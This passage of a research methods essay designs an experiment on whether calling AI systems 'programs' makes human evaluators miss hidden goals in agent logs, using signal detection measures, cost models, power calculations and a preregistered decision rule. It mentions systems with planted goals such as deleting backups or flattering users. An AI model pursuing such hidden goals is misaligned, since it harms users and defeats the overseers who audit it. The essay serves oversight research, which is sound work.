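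Result C counts against the prediction. Evaluators detect as many real goals as before and mistakenly attribute fewer, so the machine framing has made them more accurate. If the researchers had recorded only how often evaluators said yes, they would have seen just a fall in attributed goals, from 50% of systems to 44%.

The difference between A and B affects what an employer should do. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because their threshold has changed. This finding has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors had instead become less able to see the faults. Radiologists disagreed about the same X-rays partly because they had different thresholds, so they learned to go through all the images with a low threshold and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. Evaluators could do the same with logs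 if the result were A, but if it were B, they would need better evidence or better training in reading it.

How evidence is presented can shift a threshold on its own. In *Beyond Accuracy*, five language models acted as overseers and judged restaurant recommendations for 19 requests. The reviews they read always included the one that exposed any planted error. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how the other model had supposedly checked each requirement. When the reviews weren't labeled by restaurant, adding this account raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but d′ didn't fall (2.42 without the account and 2.66 with it), so the overseers became more suspicious but no worse at finding errors. The threshold moved in the opposite direction from result A, and the study tested models looking for errors rather than people looking for goals, but it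 shows why accuracy alone can't distinguish a shifted threshold from a reduced ability to detect something.

Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is independent of the threshold only if the impressions from both kinds of system follow normal curves with the same spread. If the spreads differ, d′ can fall just because evaluators have become more cautious, and result A could look like result B. Researchers can check for this with the confidence ratings, but not with yes-or-no answers alone. Three levels of confidence in each answer make a six-point scale from "very sure there is no goal" to "very sure there is". Researchers can then calculate hits and false alarms at five thresholds and see whether evaluators discriminate less well at all of them.

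### When extra caution is worth having

Whether result A is bad news depends on how common goals are and how much each kind of error costs. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give a formula for the expected value of a threshold, which weights each outcome by its probability and its payoff. If only errors matter, it becomes an expected cost for each system:

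cost = b × (miss rate) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − b) × (false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm)

where b is the share of systems that have a goal. In the experiment b is one half, and result A is an improvement only if a miss costs less than 0.8 times as much as a false alarm. Outside the experiment, goals that nobody intended may be much rarer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems have one, and count each false alarm as costing 1:

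| Briefing | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 30 | 270 | 420 | 570 |
| Machine, result A | 45 | 162 | 387 | 612 |
| Machine, result B | 45 | 270 | 495 | 720 |
| Machine, result C | 30 | 162 | 312 | 462 |

Result B is always worse than the neutral briefing and result C is always better. Result A is better if a miss is less than 7.2 times as bad as a false alarm, and worse if it is more than 7.2 times as bad. A false alarm might waste a week of investigation, while a miss might lead to a company losing its backups, so the ratio could plausibly be above or below 7.2. An evaluator should probably accept many false alarms when deciding what to investigate further, but fewer when deciding whether to accuse a developer of negligence.

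The cost formula also gives the best threshold for evaluators with a given ability to discriminate:

best c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − b) × (cost of a false alarm) / (b × (cost of a miss))]

If one system in ten has a goal, d′ is 1.05 and a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion c is 0.56. Result A's evaluators, at 0.39, are closer to it than the neutral group, at 0. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best c is −0.10 and the neutral group is closer.

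Researchers can then calculate how many misses the evidence justifies. They should tell all three groups that half the systems have a goal and that both errors are equally bad, which makes the best c zero. At that threshold, evaluators with a d′ of about 1.05 would miss 30% of goals. The extra 15 percentage points of misses in result A are therefore under-attribution, but it is mild because the total error rate rises by only 1.5 points. However, a machine framing might normally work by making people think that goals are rare, and these instructions would remove that effect.

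### How many evaluators and how many systems

Researchers planning the experiment need enough judgments to notice a fall in hits from 70% to 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgments of goal-bearing systems needed for each framing is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.70 − 0.55)² ≈ 160

Judgments by the same evaluator won't be independent, because some evaluators are better than others or say yes more readily. Ten judgments from one person therefore carry less information than one judgment from each of ten people. If each evaluator judges ten goal-bearing systems and the correlation between judgments by the same person is 0.1, researchers must multiply the required number of judgments by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. This brings the total for each framing to about 303 judgments, which takes 31 evaluators.

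Thirty-one evaluators are enough to detect the rise in misses but not to determine which kind of rise it is. Distinguishing result B (d′ = 0.65) from the neutral result (d′ = 1.05) takes about 335 independent judgments of each kind of system for each framing, or about 64 evaluators per framing after the same correction. This is probably a little high, because an evaluator who says yes readily does so for both kinds of system, and much of that tendency cancels out of d′. Even so, three groups of 64 would be 192 professionals, each reading 20 logs. Researchers who can't recruit that many could make the intentional group smaller, since the prediction mainly concerns the difference between the machine and neutral groups.

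Adding evaluators doesn't make up for having too few systems, because the effect of a machine framing may vary between systems. It might cause evaluators to miss a goal of deleting backups but make no difference to whether they notice a goal of flattering users. If the framing raises the miss rate by 15 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between systems, a study of five systems would estimate the average effect with a standard error of about 9 points even if a million people read the logs. Researchers could easily fail to detect the effect. With 40 systems, the standard error would be about 3 points. Each evaluator could read only ten of the 40, as long as different evaluators read different ones.

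The systems also need to differ in their goals and in how researchers planted those goals. Forty copies of one model with the same goal would count as little more than one system. Chen, Zheng and colleagues had a similar problem, with 4,551 judgments but only 19 tasks, so they grouped their analysis by task and repeated it 19 times, leaving out a different task each time. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that replications use new stimuli, and often more of them, as well as new participants. Only five of the 14 AuditBench behaviors look much like goals, so building 40 suitable systems may be harder than finding the evaluators.

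### What could go wrong

If a briefing keeps calling a system a program, some evaluators will guess that the researchers are testing whether the wording matters, and may look for goals more carefully to prove that it doesn't. Their answers to the final question would show who guessed. The researchers could then check whether the effect is smaller among those people, but they should keep everyone in the main analysis. One briefing may make the hypothesis easier to guess than another, so dropping the people who guessed could make the groups less comparable.

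Ratings that start near the bottom of the scale, like Roomba's rating for experience, have little room to fall. Hits can also be uninformative if the goals are too easy to find. The overseers in *Beyond Accuracy* caught at least 99% of errors on average, whatever account they read, so it was impossible to tell whether an account might hide an error that is harder to find. A small pilot with the neutral briefing would identify systems whose goals are too easy or too hard to find.

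A framing that leaks the answer is more dangerous because it can look like a real effect. If the intentional briefing implied that most of the systems have hidden objectives, evaluators would say yes more often to both kinds of system. Hits and false alarms would rise together, as they would if the framing had lowered the threshold, so d′ and c can't distinguish the two causes. Researchers would have to check for leaks beforehand by giving people the briefings without any logs and asking factual questions, such as who sets the system's tasks and which files it can reach. If the groups give different answers, the briefings differ in more than wording.

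The framing might also fail to register with evaluators. One way to check is to have them rate a few short log excerpts at the end of the session, using an adapted InStance Test with the slider from *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021). The slider runs from 0 (mechanistic) to 100 (mentalistic), and in that study ratings averaged 51 for scenes that showed the robot with a person and 31 for scenes that showed it alone. Ratings for logs with no people in them may therefore start fairly low, so a further fall could be hard to detect.

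Even if the framing registers, a null result is convincing only if the experiment could have found an effect. To check this, Hou and colleagues gave 100 extra people articles about the dangers of AI. These readers came to see AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing, so a single reading session could change opinions. Hou and colleagues also required participants to answer at least seven of nine questions about the articles correctly. An experiment on logs could include a small fourth group whose briefing adds a relevant and true fact, for example that earlier versions of some of the systems had deleted files without permission. If this didn't change participants' answers, a null result for the change in wording would be weak evidence that wording has no effect.

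The main test needs professional evaluators, even though members of the public are much cheaper and easier to find. If lay participants can't understand the logs, their d′ will be close to zero under every briefing, and the experiment will show only that they were guessing. If they do understand the logs, they may still be easier to sway than professionals. A large lay sample could be useful for improving the materials.

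Using language models to play the evaluators would be cheaper still, but *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a reason for caution. While developing a test of how well people use AI at work, the researchers told an AI to play candidates who made particular mistakes, such as sharing too much information. The AI mostly acted carefully anyway. A model told to act like a busy evaluator with a mechanistic attitude might also do better than a real one. Companies use AI systems to grade logs, so testing those graders is worthwhile, but researchers should report their results separately from those of human evaluators.

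### What would count against the prediction

Researchers should publish their decision rule before they collect any data. Otherwise, someone who believes the prediction could treat any result as support for it, by pointing to misses if they rise and to lower ratings of mind if they don't. A reasonable rule would use the difference in miss rates between the machine and neutral groups, with a 95% confidence interval that treats both the evaluators and the systems as samples:

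| Interval for the rise in misses | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely below 10 percentage points | −5 to 8 | Counts against the prediction |
| Entirely above 0, and reaching 10 or more | 6 to 20 | Supports the prediction |
| Includes both 0 and 10 | −2 to 16 | Undecided |

Under the 10-point limit, a framing matters only if it makes evaluators miss at least about one more goal in ten. The right limit depends on how much harm missed goals could do, so a company whose agents could do serious damage might choose a lower one and pay for a larger experiment. If the true effect is zero, an experiment with 64 evaluators in each group would have about an 80% chance of counting against the prediction, and the interval would extend about 7 points either side of the estimate. With 31 evaluators in each group, the chance would be about 50%. These figures assume the effect varies little from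 one system to another.

The result should count against the prediction only if the neutral group found between 50% and 90% of the goals, the slider showed that the framing had registered, and the extra fact changed the fourth group's answers. If any check fails, the result is undecided. If all three pass and the interval stays below 10 points, the prediction has failed for evaluators and systems like these, even if the machine group rated the systems much lower for agency.

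The rule should also cover the evaluators' predictions of behavior. Suppose that misses rise by 15 points, but the interval for the fall in correct predictions lies entirely below 10 points. Evaluators given the machine briefing would then be labeling fewer things as goals while expecting much the same behavior from the systems as the neutral group does. That would be a good reason to change the wording of their reports, but it would count against the claim that the machine framing kept them from recognizing the goals.
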